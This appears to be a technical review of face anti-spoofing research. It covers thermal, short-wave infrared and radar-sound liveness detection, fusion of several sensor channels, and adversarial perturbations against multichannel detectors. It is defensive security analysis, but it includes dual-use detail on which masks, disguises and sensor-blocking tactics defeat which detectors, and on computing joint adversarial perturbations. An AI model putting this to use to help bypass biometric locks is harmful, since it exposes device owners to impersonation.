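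These results don't show that a lock with several channels would fail, because these systems captured only one channel at login. A laser print held flat would still appear as a plane in a depth map. Contrast and depth reveal different flaws in a print, so a spoof with both the right contrast and some relief, which masks have by design, gets around more of the protection.

### Masks, heat and water

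A picture printed on paper or shown on a screen does not appear as a face in a thermal image, and a newly unpacked mask is too cold to pass for one. George and colleagues cite an earlier pilot study in which thermal images made masks easy to detect. This advantage shrinks as a worn mask absorbs body heat, so for WMCA the researchers warmed masks and some of the mannequin heads before filming them.

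They then trained versions of one network on different channels. The table gives the errors on people and spoofs that were not in the training data, although that data included other spoofs of the same types.

| Channels | Spoofs accepted | Live faces refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grey image | 65.7% | 0.0% |
| Depth | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| Near-infrared | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Thermal | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Grey, depth and near-infrared | 2.1% | 0.0% |
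| All four | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Thermal images gave the best results even though the masks were warmed. A blower may heat a mask more evenly than blood vessels heat a face, which would leave a difference the network could detect. The result may also reflect the prints and screens, which made up two fifths of the spoof recordings and were not warmed. The published results do not break down each channel's errors by type of spoof, so the thermal error rate for warm masks could be considerably higher than the overall 3.1%.

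The grey-image result understates how well an ordinary camera can perform. The network discarded colour, and most of its layers for this channel were left unchanged after training to recognise people. A different network, which used colour, accepted 17.2% of the spoofs and rejected 5.7% of live faces. The order of the infrared channels also depended on the method. An older texture-based method accepted 12.5% of spoofs with near-infrared images and 24.1% with thermal images. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects how well each channel suited one network.

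With all four channels, the network rejected every print, screen, mask and mannequin head at a threshold that also rejected 1% of live faces. The only attacks it missed involved glasses. However, George and colleagues counted 50 frames from each recording as separate samples, and such frames are far from independent.

Short-wave infrared imaging is another way to recognise skin. Like near-infrared imaging, it measures reflected light, but mostly at longer wavelengths. Water strongly absorbs light around 1,430 nm, so skin, which contains a lot of water, looks dark at that wavelength, while a paper mask stays bright even when warmed.

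A camera cannot simply look for darkness, since a poorly lit mask is dark too. Heusch, George and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks*, therefore compare two wavelengths at each pixel:

d = (I₁ − I₂) / (I₁ + I₂),

where I₁ and I₂ are the brightnesses at the two wavelengths. Suppose skin reflects 5% of the light at 1,450 nm and 40% at 1,200 nm, and a mask reflects 45% and 50%. Then d is about −0.78 for skin and −0.05 for the mask. If the lamps dim by half at both wavelengths, both values stay the same. The researchers computed 42 such differences from seven wavelengths, and an automatic search for the most useful ones kept only two for one of their networks when the spoofs were masks, screens and prints. Both compared 1,200 nm with a wavelength at which water absorbs more.

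They tested the method on HQ-WMCA, a successor to WMCA with live recordings of 51 people and 2,349 recordings of spoofs and disguises. It adds short-wave infrared to the channels of WMCA. Four versions of the short-wave detector accepted none of the 440 test recordings of masks, mannequin heads and screens, and refused between 0.9% and 2.2% of live faces. The test set contained no prints. A network that used only colour did almost as well, accepting 2.0% of the spoofs and refusing no live faces. The four-channel network from WMCA also accepted no spoofs but refused 9.5% of live faces.

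### Glasses, wigs and make-up

When somebody puts on paper glasses, most of the face is still real, with the right shape, temperature and water content, so the detector has to identify the attack from a small area around the eyes. That area also varies a great deal among genuine users, because many of them wear glasses. In thermal images, even ordinary lenses hide the eyes, because glass blocks the radiation from the skin behind it. George and colleagues found that the false glasses resembled medical glasses in most channels. Their four-channel network accepted 9.2% of the false glasses, and 84% when it was trained without them. They expect similar trouble with partial masks on the lower face, where a detector has to accept genuine users with beards.

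Short-wave infrared solved this problem in HQ-WMCA, which also includes disguises that leave the skin exposed. The table shows how often the detector accepted each disguise as an ordinary live face.

| Disguise | Colour | Short-wave infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 69.3% | 0.6% |
| Make-up | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| Temporary facial tattoo | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| Wig | 95.2% | 94.7% |

The material of the glasses stood out in short-wave infrared, and the detector rejected almost all of them and practically no live people. The tattoos were obvious in colour but disappeared in short-wave infrared, where the camera recorded the skin beneath them. A lock that required both checks to pass would reject nearly all the glasses and all the tattoos. It would stop few wigs, because each check accepted about 95% of them, so at least about 90% must have passed both, whatever the correlation between the checks'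 errors.

Heusch and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether wearing a wig is an attack. The standard for testing spoof detection counts attempts to conceal one's identity as attacks, but the person under the wig is alive, so a detector that classifies them as live is correct. Make-up that imitates somebody else is a greater concern for a face-recognition lock. The sensors still measure the relief and warmth of a real face, so the matcher has to detect that it belongs to the wrong person.

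Training on disguises can also make a network worse at detecting other spoofs. When the researchers trained and tested on masks, screens and disguises together, the four-channel network from WMCA accepted 59.8% of the 784 test recordings, compared with 15.7% for the colour-only network. Even if the four-channel network accepted all 344 disguises, it must also have accepted at least about 125 of the 440 masks, mannequin heads and screens, whereas it accepted none of these in the test without disguises. Learning to reject a wig on a living person probably made the network rely less on the clues that separate skin from silicone.

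The two networks had different designs, so this comparison does not show that depth and infrared did harm. The four-channel design accepted only 7% to 10% of the same recordings when it used short-wave infrared differences instead of its usual channels.

### Custom masks against phones and tablets

The laboratory results do not show how well commercial devices resist good masks. In August 2026, *UiAs* reported tests on phones and tablets from four manufacturers. A user enrolled their face, and another person then tried to unlock the device while wearing a mask of that user. The masks succeeded in 63.33%, 83.33% and 36.67% of attempts on the phones of three manufacturers and in 73.33% on the tablets of the fourth, an average of 64.17%. Flat spoofs failed on every device.

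These rates cover the whole login. Three of the four exceed 40%, the most that Android allows for a single type of spoof, even in its weakest class. However, a custom mask may be harder to reject than the masks in a certification test.

*UiAs* does not state which devices had depth or infrared sensors, and it withholds the names of manufacturers and models to avoid helping attackers. The failure of flat spoofs does not show which sensors were present, because a detector with only a colour camera can reject prints and screens by their texture. If the devices measured depth, the masks defeated colour and depth together; otherwise, the results only confirm that masks can fool an ordinary camera, so the average cannot be used as evidence for either claim.

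The number of devices is also unclear. The text mentions three models from each manufacturer and 30 attempts on each device, but the results give one rate per manufacturer. All four rates correspond to whole numbers of successes in 30 attempts (19, 25, 11 and 22). If each rate combined 90 attempts on three models, this would happen by chance about once in 81 times. The rates may therefore describe a single model per manufacturer, or ten attempts on each of three models.

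The researchers also tried their masks on four open-source matchers, which have no spoof detector. ArcFace accepted 95.6% of the attempts, GhostFaceNet 92.3%, AdaFace 86.2% and FaceNet 56.3%. According to the paper's text, flat spoofs failed against most of these matchers, but its table shows that they succeeded against two of the four. Their failure against the other two is surprising, since matchers normally accept clear photographs.

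### Listening for skin

*UiAs* mainly presents a detector that could stop such masks using radar and sound. The device sends radio waves at 76 to 81 GHz and sound at 17 to 22 kHz towards a face about 20 cm away, and records the echoes. The strength of a radio echo depends partly on how the material responds to electric fields, and a sound echo depends partly on the material's density and stiffness. Silicone can have the colour and shape of a face and still differ from living tissue in these properties.

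The shape of the face affects sound and radar echoes much more than the material does. In a pilot with three people, detectors that used sound, radar or both distinguished skin from masks with 93% to 98% accuracy when they were trained and tested on the same person. On a different person, accuracy fell to between 57% and 62%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Combining the two signals did not help, because both carried the same information about the person's shape.

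The proposed detector turns this overlap to its advantage. A neural network converts each echo into a list of numbers and learns to bring the two lists into the same order and scale. Roughly,

radar = shape + radar response of the material,

sound = shape + sound response of the material.

Subtracting one signal from the other removes the shape and leaves the difference between the two responses to the material. Real echoes do not add up this neatly, and the equations describe what the training encourages the network to produce. As a check, another classifier was trained to tell seven people apart. It was right 20.5% of the time using the difference between the two signals, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing, and 79.9% of the time using a sum of them.

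The detector then compares the result with a stored reference for clean skin, using the same cosine similarity as a face matcher. If the similarity s exceeds a learned threshold δ, the detector classifies the face as live. It can in principle reject anything that does not resemble skin, including new materials that a detector trained to recognise silicone might miss. Further training with glasses and face coverings teaches it to ignore such items when genuine users wear them.

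Fourteen people contributed 38,500 pairs of radar and sound recordings. Accuracy was 99.4% when the same people appeared in training and testing. The more demanding test used twelve people for training and the other two for testing, in seven rounds, with a silicone mask of someone outside the group as the spoof.

| Detector, tested on new people | Masks accepted | Live faces refused |
|---|---|---|
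| MiniFAS (camera only) | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| AFace (sound only) | 44.4% | 54.6% |
| MID (radar only) | 16.2% | 71.6% |
| mmFAS (adapted to radar and sound) | 24.7% | 75.7% |
| *UiAs* | 4.8% | 8.7% |

The new detector's overall accuracy was 93.25%. It fell to 53.25% without the subtraction, to 59.25% without the alignment of the two signals, and to 64.5% without the training that pulls faces towards the skin reference, so all three steps seem necessary for people the system does not know. Accuracy was at least 91.2% at distances from 15 to 25 cm and at least 88.0% with the head turned by up to 35 degrees. It was at least 92.2% for masks covered with moist sheets that made them more like skin, and for latex and resin masks, although the only masks in training were silicone.

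A refusal rate of 8.7% means that about one honest attempt in eleven fails, which would annoy phone users. The detector does not check identity, so it has to work alongside a camera and a matcher. *UiAs* assumes that the camera rejects masks with visible edges and that no attacker sends false radio or sound signals to the sensors. The method's performance with sensors from another manufacturer is unknown.

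The biggest weakness is that all the spoofs in the test on new people came from a single custom mask, which portrayed one of the researchers. The wearer changed from round to round, but the mask's outer surface and material stayed the same, and the network had already trained on a generic mask of that material. The tests with latex and resin make it less likely that the detector had only learned to recognise one kind of silicone, but they do not show how well it would detect masks of many different people. A custom mask costs about $2,000, so making one for each of the 14 participants would have cost about $28,000.

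## Spoof detectors that learn from several channels

When Heusch and colleagues added wigs and tattoos to the training data, a four-channel network became much worse at rejecting masks, although its sensors had not changed. How much extra channels protect against spoofing therefore depends on what the network learns from them, which is partly determined by where the network combines them.

### Early, in the features or late

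With early fusion, the detector stacks the color and depth images before the first layer, so each pixel holds four numbers, for red, green, blue and distance. The network can compare the channels point by point and detect, for example, the shading of a nose on a flat surface. For this to work, the two images have to line up closely.

With feature fusion, each channel has its own branch, which turns its image into an embedding, and the detector joins the embeddings. In the network of George and Marcel (2021), in *Cross Modal Focal Loss for RGBD Face Anti-Spoofing*, each branch produces 384 numbers and the final layer reads all 768. By then, each branch has averaged its features over the whole face, so the final layer can't compare individual points. With late fusion, each channel produces its own liveness score, and a rule such as the sum or the product combines the scores. (Some papers, including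 this one, also call the joining of embeddings late fusion.)

A network that trains on all channels together can come to rely on one of them. If it adds a colour score and a depth score and converts the total into a probability p of the right answer, the training correction to both branches is proportional to 1 − p. When most of the training spoofs are flat, depth alone soon gives the right answer. Once p reaches 0.99, the colour branch receives a correction of 0.01, one fiftieth of what it received when the network was guessing. It stops learning before it can recognise much, so it is little help against a mask whose relief is realistic enough to fool the depth branch.

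In *mmFAS*, Chen, Xie and colleagues trained ten existing detectors and their own on one dataset and tested them on others. On the printed photographs of CASIA-SURF, four colour-only networks had error rates of 42% to 59% (guessing gives 50%), while two networks that also used depth and near-infrared had error rates of about 10%. On WMCA, which has many masks, the same two networks had error rates of 58% and 69%, worse than both guessing and the colour-only networks. A detector that had learned to look for flatness would behave this way, although differences in how the datasets process their images could also contribute.

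Chen and colleagues conclude that networks with several channels may generalise worse than single-channel ones unless training first aligns the channels, by making the embeddings of the same capture similar across them. Their tests support this only partly. Single channels reached an average accuracy of 69% to 71%, and one pair of channels reached only 60%, so adding a channel can lower accuracy. But all three channels together reached 74% without alignment. Alignment raised this to 79% when combined with an attention step, and lowered it to between 56% and 65% without one.

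### Cross-modal focal loss

One remedy is to give each branch its own classifier and its own loss (the number that training tries to reduce), so that the colour branch has to learn even when depth already gives the answer. However, this causes a problem when a spoof is not visible in one of the channels. Make-up, for example, leaves a depth map unchanged, so a depth branch trained to detect it can reduce its loss only by memorising coincidences in the training data, such as how the people wearing make-up held their heads.

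George and Marcel therefore reduce a branch's loss when the other branch has the right answer. Let p be the probability that the depth branch assigns to the correct class, live or spoof, and q the probability that the colour branch assigns to it. The ordinary loss for the depth branch is −log p. Cross-modal focal loss multiplies it by a factor that depends on both branches:

L_depth = −α (1 − w)^γ log p, with w = q × 2pq/(p + q).

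Here α is the class weight, and γ, which is set to 3, controls how strongly the factor acts. The fraction 2pq/(p + q) is the harmonic mean of the two probabilities, which is low if either is low. The table applies the formula, with α = 1, to a face with make-up that the detector should classify as a spoof.

| Depth branch (p) | Colour branch (q) | Ordinary loss | Cross-modal focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
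| 0.10, confidently wrong | 0.95 | 2.30 | 1.31 |
| 0.50, undecided | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 0.50, undecided | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

In the second row, w = 0.95 × 0.655 = 0.62, so the factor is 0.38³ ≈ 0.05. Training still pushes the depth branch away from a confident mistake, but pushes it little further once it is undecided. If the colour branch is also wrong, the loss returns to nearly its full value, because at least one branch must learn to detect the spoof.

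The colour branch has the same loss with p and q exchanged. A third classifier reads the joined embeddings and has the ordinary loss. Training minimises

L = (1 − λ) L_joint + λ (L_depth + L_colour), with λ = 0.5,

and at login only the joint classifier's score counts.

George and Marcel tested the method on unseen attacks by leaving out one type of spoof at a time. The table compares it with early fusion and with the same three classifiers trained with the ordinary loss. All figures are average classification error rates (ACER).

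| Spoof left out of training | Early fusion | Three classifiers, ordinary loss | Three classifiers, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMCA, flexible masks | 49.7% | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| WMCA, glasses | 16.0% | 37.6% | 33.5% |
| WMCA, mean of seven types | 10.5% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| HQ-WMCA, make-up | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| HQ-WMCA, mean of eight types | 19.6% | 13.3% | 11.6% |

Flexible masks account for four fifths of the new loss's improvement on WMCA. Make-up, the example that motivated the method, remained one of the hardest attacks, and early fusion handled it better. The improvement on HQ-WMCA is also less certain than it looks. The mean error was 13.3% without the new loss (γ = 0), and 12.5%, 13.5%, 11.6% and 12.6% with γ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Setting γ to 2 was slightly worse than not using the new loss, and if the researchers picked γ = 3 from these same results, the 11.6% somewhat understates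 the error.

Because each branch has its own classifier, the detector can also work with one sensor. On HQ-WMCA, the colour branch alone had a mean error of 12.0%, the depth branch alone 30.6%, and both together 11.6%. The new loss improved the colour branch by 3.4 points, which is useful for devices that have only an ordinary camera. But using the depth camera at login lowered the mean error by only 0.4 points, so these results are weak evidence for buying one.

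The ranking changed when George and Marcel trained on one dataset and tested on the other. With training on WMCA, their detector's error rose from 1.7% on WMCA to 29.1% on HQ-WMCA, while early fusion's error rose from 1.8% to 25.0%. With training on HQ-WMCA and testing on WMCA, their detector's error was 18.2% and early fusion's was 11.7%. The datasets also used different depth cameras. WMCA's used projected dots, and HQ-WMCA's used stereo.

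### Comparing channels with each other

Cross-modal focal loss adjusts how much each channel has to learn. CTNet, the detector in *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions*, also uses the relationship between channels. It computes a transition by subtracting a face's colour embedding from its depth embedding. These transitions tend to be similar across live faces and vary more across spoofs.

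During training, CTNet keeps a running average of the live embeddings in each channel. It pulls the transitions of live faces towards the average live transition and pushes those of spoofs away. At login, it compares a face's transitions with the live averages using the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together. If embeddings had only three numbers, the average live transition between two channels might be (3, 1, −4). A live face with the transition (2, 1, −3) has r = 0.996, and a print with (−1, 3, −2) has r = 0.42. CTNet adds up 1 − r over the three pairs of channels, so this pair adds 0.004 to the live face's total and 0.58 to the print's. The spoof score gives equal weight to this total and a second one, which measures how far each embedding lies from the live average in its own channel.

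In the paper's tests, transitions alone worked better than distances alone. This may be because subtraction removes any change that affects two embeddings equally, much as it removed the shape of the face from the radar and sound signals. A new camera or different lighting could cause such a change, although it might not affect both channels equally.

CTNet handles missing sensors with two additional branches that use the colour image to estimate the embeddings that the infrared and depth branches would have produced. The table shows its errors when some or all of the sensors supply real data. The researchers trained it on CASIA-SURF and CeFA, which has the same three channels, and tested it on new recordings from these datasets and on WMCA.

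| Real channels at login | Same datasets | New dataset (WMCA) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5.79% | 22.56% |
| Colour and infrared | 4.71% | 18.76% |
| Colour and depth | 1.33% | 17.16% |
| All three | 1.17% | 16.51% |

On familiar datasets, colour alone produced about five times as many errors as all three channels, and adding a real depth map removed nearly all of the difference. On WMCA, changing the dataset increased errors more than removing the sensors did. A colour-only login there had an error of 35.1% with blank images in place of the missing ones and none of the new training steps. The imitated embeddings reduced this only moderately, to 32.1%, and the other training goals brought it down to 22.6%.

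When each type of spoof in WMCA was left out of training in turn, CTNet's mean error was 2.29%, compared with 7.6% for cross-modal focal loss. However, CTNet also used infrared images, which the older detector did not, and the thresholds were chosen differently. CTNet uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold that maximises 1 − APCER − BPCER and therefore minimises ACER. If the researchers calculated it from the test scores, no other threshold could have given a lower error. George and Marcel fixed the threshold for cross-modal focal loss on separate recordings. Even with this possible advantage, CTNet's error on unseen glasses was 13.45%.

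### Adapting to a new building

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled data to adjust a trained network to new surroundings. For example, a company that installs a lock at a new site can collect many face images there without knowing for certain which ones show live people. *Robust Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing with Domain Adaptation* (Hsu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to detectors with several channels. The network has to label the new images itself, so if it labels a mask as live, it then trains on the wrong label.

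To make these labels more reliable, the method scores each capture ten times per channel, each time switching off a random part of the features. It gives more weight to channels whose scores vary less. Suppose the liveness scores are 0.3 for colour, 0.4 for infrared and 0.9 for depth, with variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The plain average is 0.53, so the network would label the capture as live. The method weights the scores by 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17, which lowers the average to 0.44 and changes the label to "spoof". But a steady score can still be wrong. A mask with excellent relief may produce a high, stable depth score, and the method would then give depth the largest weight.

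Another safeguard tests each update on a copy of the network. The real network then learns from the update in proportion to how much it lowers the loss on the next batch of images, and learns almost nothing from it if the loss rises. But the labels for the next batch also come from the network, so this safeguard favours updates that agree with the network's existing predictions.

When a sensor is missing, the method derives substitute features from the remaining channels. It also uses them when every sensor works. The depth features are then

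f = (f_depth + f_from colour + f_from infrared)/3,

so only one third of what the detector treats as depth comes from the depth camera. Averaging makes sense if depth maps are noisy. For security it has a cost, because an attacker who controls the colour image also controls a third of the supposed depth evidence.

Hsu and colleagues trained their network on three datasets at a time and adapted it to a fourth. With all channels, the mean error over the four combinations was 12.6%, compared with 19.3% for the best earlier method, which did not adapt, and 28.3% for cross-modal focal loss. In a separate set of tests with missing channels, the error was 19.5% without depth, 19.8% without infrared and 21.6% without either. When WMCA was the new dataset and all channels were present, the careful labelling reduced the error from 18.2% to 8.6%. In all these tests, the network adapted to the same recordings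 that it then classified. In real use, an attacker could present the same spoof repeatedly, and if the network mislabelled it and adapted to it, later attempts might be more likely to succeed.

### Generating the missing image

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FMA-Net*, fill in missing channels with pictures. A version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, receives the colour image and an instruction such as "Transform this image into infrared". For training, the researchers take a compressed depth map or infrared image z₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

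z_t = a_t z₀ + σ_t ε, with a_t² + σ_t² = 1.

The generator learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the colour image and the instruction. To produce a new image, it starts from noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step.

The detector is based on CLIP, a network that maps images and text into the same embedding space. For each channel, it measures the cosine similarity between the face and learned descriptions of "bona fide" and "spoof", then adds up the similarities across channels. This is the sum rule again, which has a known weakness against a forgery in one channel. An adapter combines the overall structure of the face with local detail, and an alignment step trains the detector to produce similar features for real and generated images.

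The researchers randomly removed depth, infrared or both in 70% or 100% of cases. With all real channels, the error on known attacks was 0.66% on WMCA and 0.14% on PADISI-Face, a dataset of 182 people.

| Missing channel | WMCA, 70% | WMCA, 100% | PADISI-Face, 70% | PADISI-Face, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2.15% | 2.55% | 0.48% | 0.39% |
| Infrared | 2.78% | 1.70% | 0.74% | 1.11% |
| Both, always together | 3.88% | 5.23% | 0.74% | 0.91% |
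| Both, independently | 4.05% | 5.23% | 1.43% | 0.91% |

If each channel independently has a 70% chance of being missing, both are missing in 49% of captures, only one is missing in 42%, and neither is missing in 9%. An attacker who can block sensors would block them every time, so the columns for 100% are more relevant to security. On WMCA, the error was eight times as high with both channels missing.

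When both channels were always missing from WMCA, FMA-Net had the lowest error rate of the methods compared, at 5.23%, against 5.99% for CoOp, a method that learns the text descriptions. The generated images may not explain this advantage, because FMA-Net with generated images but without its adapter and alignment step had exactly the same three error rates as CoOp in the 100% tests. If these are the same experiments, the 0.76-point improvement came from the adapter and alignment step. In another test, with 70% of WMCA captures incomplete, Gao and colleagues report an error rate of 0.60% after filling every gap. That is lower than the error rate with real sensors and hard to reconcile with the 2% to 4% in the table.

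The alignment step helped in most tests within WMCA but increased the error in 11 of 14 transfer tests between WMCA and PADISI-Face. When the detector was trained on WMCA and tested on PADISI-Face with both channels always missing, alignment raised the error from 10.6% to 21.8%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the generator carries over the look of the original cameras, and that making its images resemble real ones from those cameras doesn't prepare the detector for different cameras. With training on PADISI-Face and testing on WMCA, an older network using two channels had errors of 12.1% and 12.6%, while FMA-Net's lowest error with one channel always missing was 17.8%.

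The paper also uses PADISI-Face to compare networks with different channels, leaving out one of nine attack types at a time. The table shows some of the results. ViT and MC-PixBiS are network designs, and E and H mark their Euclidean and hyperbolic versions, which measure distances between embeddings differently.

| Network | Channels | Mean of nine types | Disguised eyes | Partial paper glasses | Silicone masks |
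|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | colour | 8.93% | 22.33% | 41.18% | 3.99% |
| ViT-H-H | colour | 5.16% | 18.04% | 10.17% | 5.14% |
| ViT-E-E | colour, depth | 6.62% | 24.43% | 14.31% | 3.18% |
| MC-PixBiS-E-H | colour, depth | 3.15% | 1.35% | 18.45% | 0.41% |
| FMA-Net | colour, depth, infrared | 3.17% | 12.99% | 0.00% | 7.58% |

Across the networks in the comparison, the mean error ranges from 5.16% to 8.93% with colour alone and from 3.15% to 6.62% with colour and depth. Depth seems to help on average, but the best colour-only network had a lower mean error than the worst network that also used depth. Part of the difference between any two detectors may therefore come from their design rather than their sensors.

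Partial paper glasses account for almost two thirds of the errors of MC-PixBiS-E-H, the best network with colour and depth. Its ACER on them was 18.45%, which means that it accepted about 36% of the glasses if it refused 1% of live people. FMA-Net made no errors on these glasses but did considerably worse on disguised eyes and silicone masks, so an attacker who knew which of the two detectors a lock used would choose a spoof accordingly.

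### When a sensor returns nothing

Tolerating missing channels keeps sunlight and broken hardware from locking people out, but it also lets an attacker choose which detector to face. Suppose a lock accepts 1% of spoofs with all its sensors and 10% with colour alone, and the depth camera fails in 1% of captures. Averaged over random failures, the lock accepts only 1.09% of spoofs. But an attacker who covers the depth camera faces the colour-only detector every time and succeeds in 10% of attempts.

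A generated depth map does not restore the lost protection because it is estimated from the colour image and adds no new measurement. A generator can still improve accuracy by highlighting clues that the detector would have missed. In examples from Gao and colleagues, the maps generated for prints and screens lacked the relief of a face, presumably because the colour images contained traces of paper or glass. If a print left no such traces, the generator would have no basis for telling it from a real face. Gao and colleagues conclude that generated channels cannot fully replace captured ones.

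Tests with generated depth can also be too easy. Chen and colleagues had no depth maps for HQ-WMCA, so they generated them from the colour images, then removed the depth by hand for prints and screens to imitate what a real sensor would record. This required knowing which recordings showed flat spoofs. A lock would not have that information, so the results on these spoofs are weak evidence of how well generated depth would work in use.

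Removing channels at random during training has another disadvantage. If this happens equally often for live faces and spoofs, the network learns that a missing channel is not a sign of an attack, although in real use it may be one. For example, if depth is missing in 1% of honest logins but half of all attackers cover the depth sensor, a missing depth map is 50 times as common in attacks as in honest logins.

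A lock could ask for a PIN whenever a required sensor returns nothing. It could also apply a stricter threshold when it has only the colour image, but this would reject more legitimate users in bad light. Neither rule helps if the attacker leaves the sensor uncovered and makes it record a believable face.

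## Adversarial perturbations of one channel or of all

An attacker can use an adversarial perturbation to make a sensor's data pass for a live face without a convincing physical object. George and Marcel argue that a detector with several channels is harder to fool because deceiving them all at once takes considerable effort. That is plausible when the attacker has to make a mask, but a second channel adds almost no work for an attacker who can alter the data in software and has a copy of the network, because they can compute the changes to both channels in one calculation.

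### One perturbation for each channel

Let f be a spoof detector that reads the channels x₁ to x_k, and let y be the right answer, here "spoof". The loss L is a number that grows as the detector's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for one perturbation δᵢ per channel that will

maximise L(f(x₁ + δ₁, …, x_k + δ_k), y), with no value in δᵢ larger than εᵢ.

Each channel has its own budget εᵢ, and a budget of zero leaves that channel unchanged, so the same formula covers single-channel and joint attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adds a mask to each perturbation to limit the changes to one region of the image, such as the pixels a sticker covers. An attacker who also has to get past a matcher adds a second goal to the formula, as in the attack on a matcher and a spoof detector through a single image.

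The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem approximately in one step. It calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Then it moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

δᵢ = εᵢ × sign(∂L/∂xᵢ).

Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the inputs together, so an attack on two channels takes about as long to compute as an attack on one.

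The gradient describes the network only near the original image, and a full step may overshoot. Suppose that moving by δ in the direction FGSM chooses raises the liveness score by 40δ − 800δ². With a budget of 0.04, FGSM goes straight to the limit and gains 0.32. The best point was at 0.025, where the gain is 0.5. Projected gradient descent (PGD) would find it, because it takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

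xᵢ ← clip(xᵢ + αᵢ × sign(∂L/∂xᵢ)).

Here αᵢ is the step size, and "clip" limits each pixel's total change to its budget. Robustness to FGSM alone is weak evidence of general robustness, because a network can withstand FGSM's single long step and still fail against several short ones.

### What the budgets add up to

For a linear detector, one can calculate the strongest possible attack exactly. Let it read a grey image x₁ and a depth map x₂, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and compute the liveness score

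S = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + b,

with one weight per pixel. The perturbations change the score by w₁ · δ₁ + w₂ · δ₂. A pixel with weight w contributes most when it moves by the whole budget in the direction of the weight's sign, which adds ε|w|. Over all the pixels, the largest shift is

ε₁‖w₁‖₁ + ε₂‖w₂‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM finds this attack in one step, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

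Suppose a spoof scores 1.0 below the threshold, and the absolute weights sum to 30 for the image and 10 for depth.

| Channels attacked | Both budgets 0.04 | Both budgets 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 1.2, succeeds | 0.9, fails |
| Depth only | 0.4, fails | 0.3, fails |
| Image and depth | 1.6, succeeds | 1.2, succeeds |

At a perturbation size of 0.04, about ten grey levels out of 255, altering the image alone fools the detector, even with the depth map unchanged. At 0.03, attacks on either channel alone fail, but an attack on both succeeds. A manufacturer that tested the channels only one at a time at 0.03 would wrongly conclude that the detector was safe.

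Ordinary sensor noise of the same size does far less harm. If the image has 112 by 112 pixels with weights of equal size, random changes of plus or minus 0.04 largely cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.01. The adversarial perturbation shifts it by 1.2, or 112 times as much, because the changes to all the pixels move the score in the same direction. A second channel that makes a system much more reliable in bad light may therefore add little protection against an optimised attack.

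The result changes if the lock scores each channel separately and requires both to pass. Suppose the same spoof falls 0.65 short in the image and 0.35 short in depth. An attack on the image alone then fails at any budget, because the depth score stays 0.35 too low. At a budget of 0.04, the joint attack can raise the image score by up to 1.2 and the depth score by up to 0.4, which is enough for both to pass. At 0.03 it can raise the depth score by only 0.3, so the lock rejects an attack that would have defeated the detector that adds the evidence from both channels.

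This protection disappears when a mask or the attacker's own face passes the depth check, because the attacker then only has to perturb the colour image. It also weakens if the lock crops the depth map using a bounding box from the colour image.

### Tests on faces

Mao, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *Research on Multimodality Face Antispoofing Model Based on Adversarial Attacks*, tested multichannel spoof detectors against white-box and black-box attacks. According to their abstract, adversarial examples reduced accuracy from over 90% to about 10%. The attacks therefore reversed most of the detectors' answers and left them less accurate than random guessing, which would be right half the time on equal numbers of live faces and spoofs.

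This is direct evidence that extra channels alone do not make a face spoof detector robust. But the abstract gives only one overall figure, without separating attacks on colour, on depth and on all channels together, and it does not state the perturbation budgets. If the researchers perturbed live faces as well as spoofs, some of the 90% of wrong answers were also rejected live people rather than accepted spoofs.

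Work on faces since then has mostly dealt with one channel at a time. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes a patch that people do not notice but that looks dark to a near-infrared camera. The attack needs no knowledge of the matcher's internals. It shows that near-infrared matchers are vulnerable to physical adversarial examples, but does not show whether the attack would work on a system that also used colour or depth.

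*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a large competition to detect or withstand perturbed faces. The practice data came from CelebA and LFW, two collections of ordinary photographs, while the final test used visa-style photographs. The final test contained 44,000 evasion attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks, produced by four attack methods. The organisers optimised two of these on a substitute matcher. The other two involved no optimisation; one altered the most significant bits of the pixel values, and the other drew a grid of black lines over the face.

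Research on multichannel detectors, such as that of Gao and colleagues, has concentrated on physical spoofs and missing sensors. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to perturb both a face system's colour image and its depth or infrared image, with a separate budget for each. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on machines that act in the physical world, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the overlooked problems in that field too.

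### Evidence from streets, music and objects

Detailed experiments exist for other tasks, such as labeling street scenes. They are an imperfect guide to face recognition, because a scene-labeling network must label every pixel, whereas a face recognition system can reject an input. But the networks combine their channels in much the same ways, so the experiments can show what an untouched channel contributes when another is attacked.

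Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked MFNet, a network that uses a colour image and a thermal image to divide street scenes into cars, people and other classes. The dataset contains 1,569 image pairs. Performance is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area they cover. The table shows how much of the original performance remained after a PGD attack.

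| Budget, out of 255 | Colour attacked | Thermal attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.8% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 36.9% | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| 40 | 28.6% | 33.2% | 27.3% |

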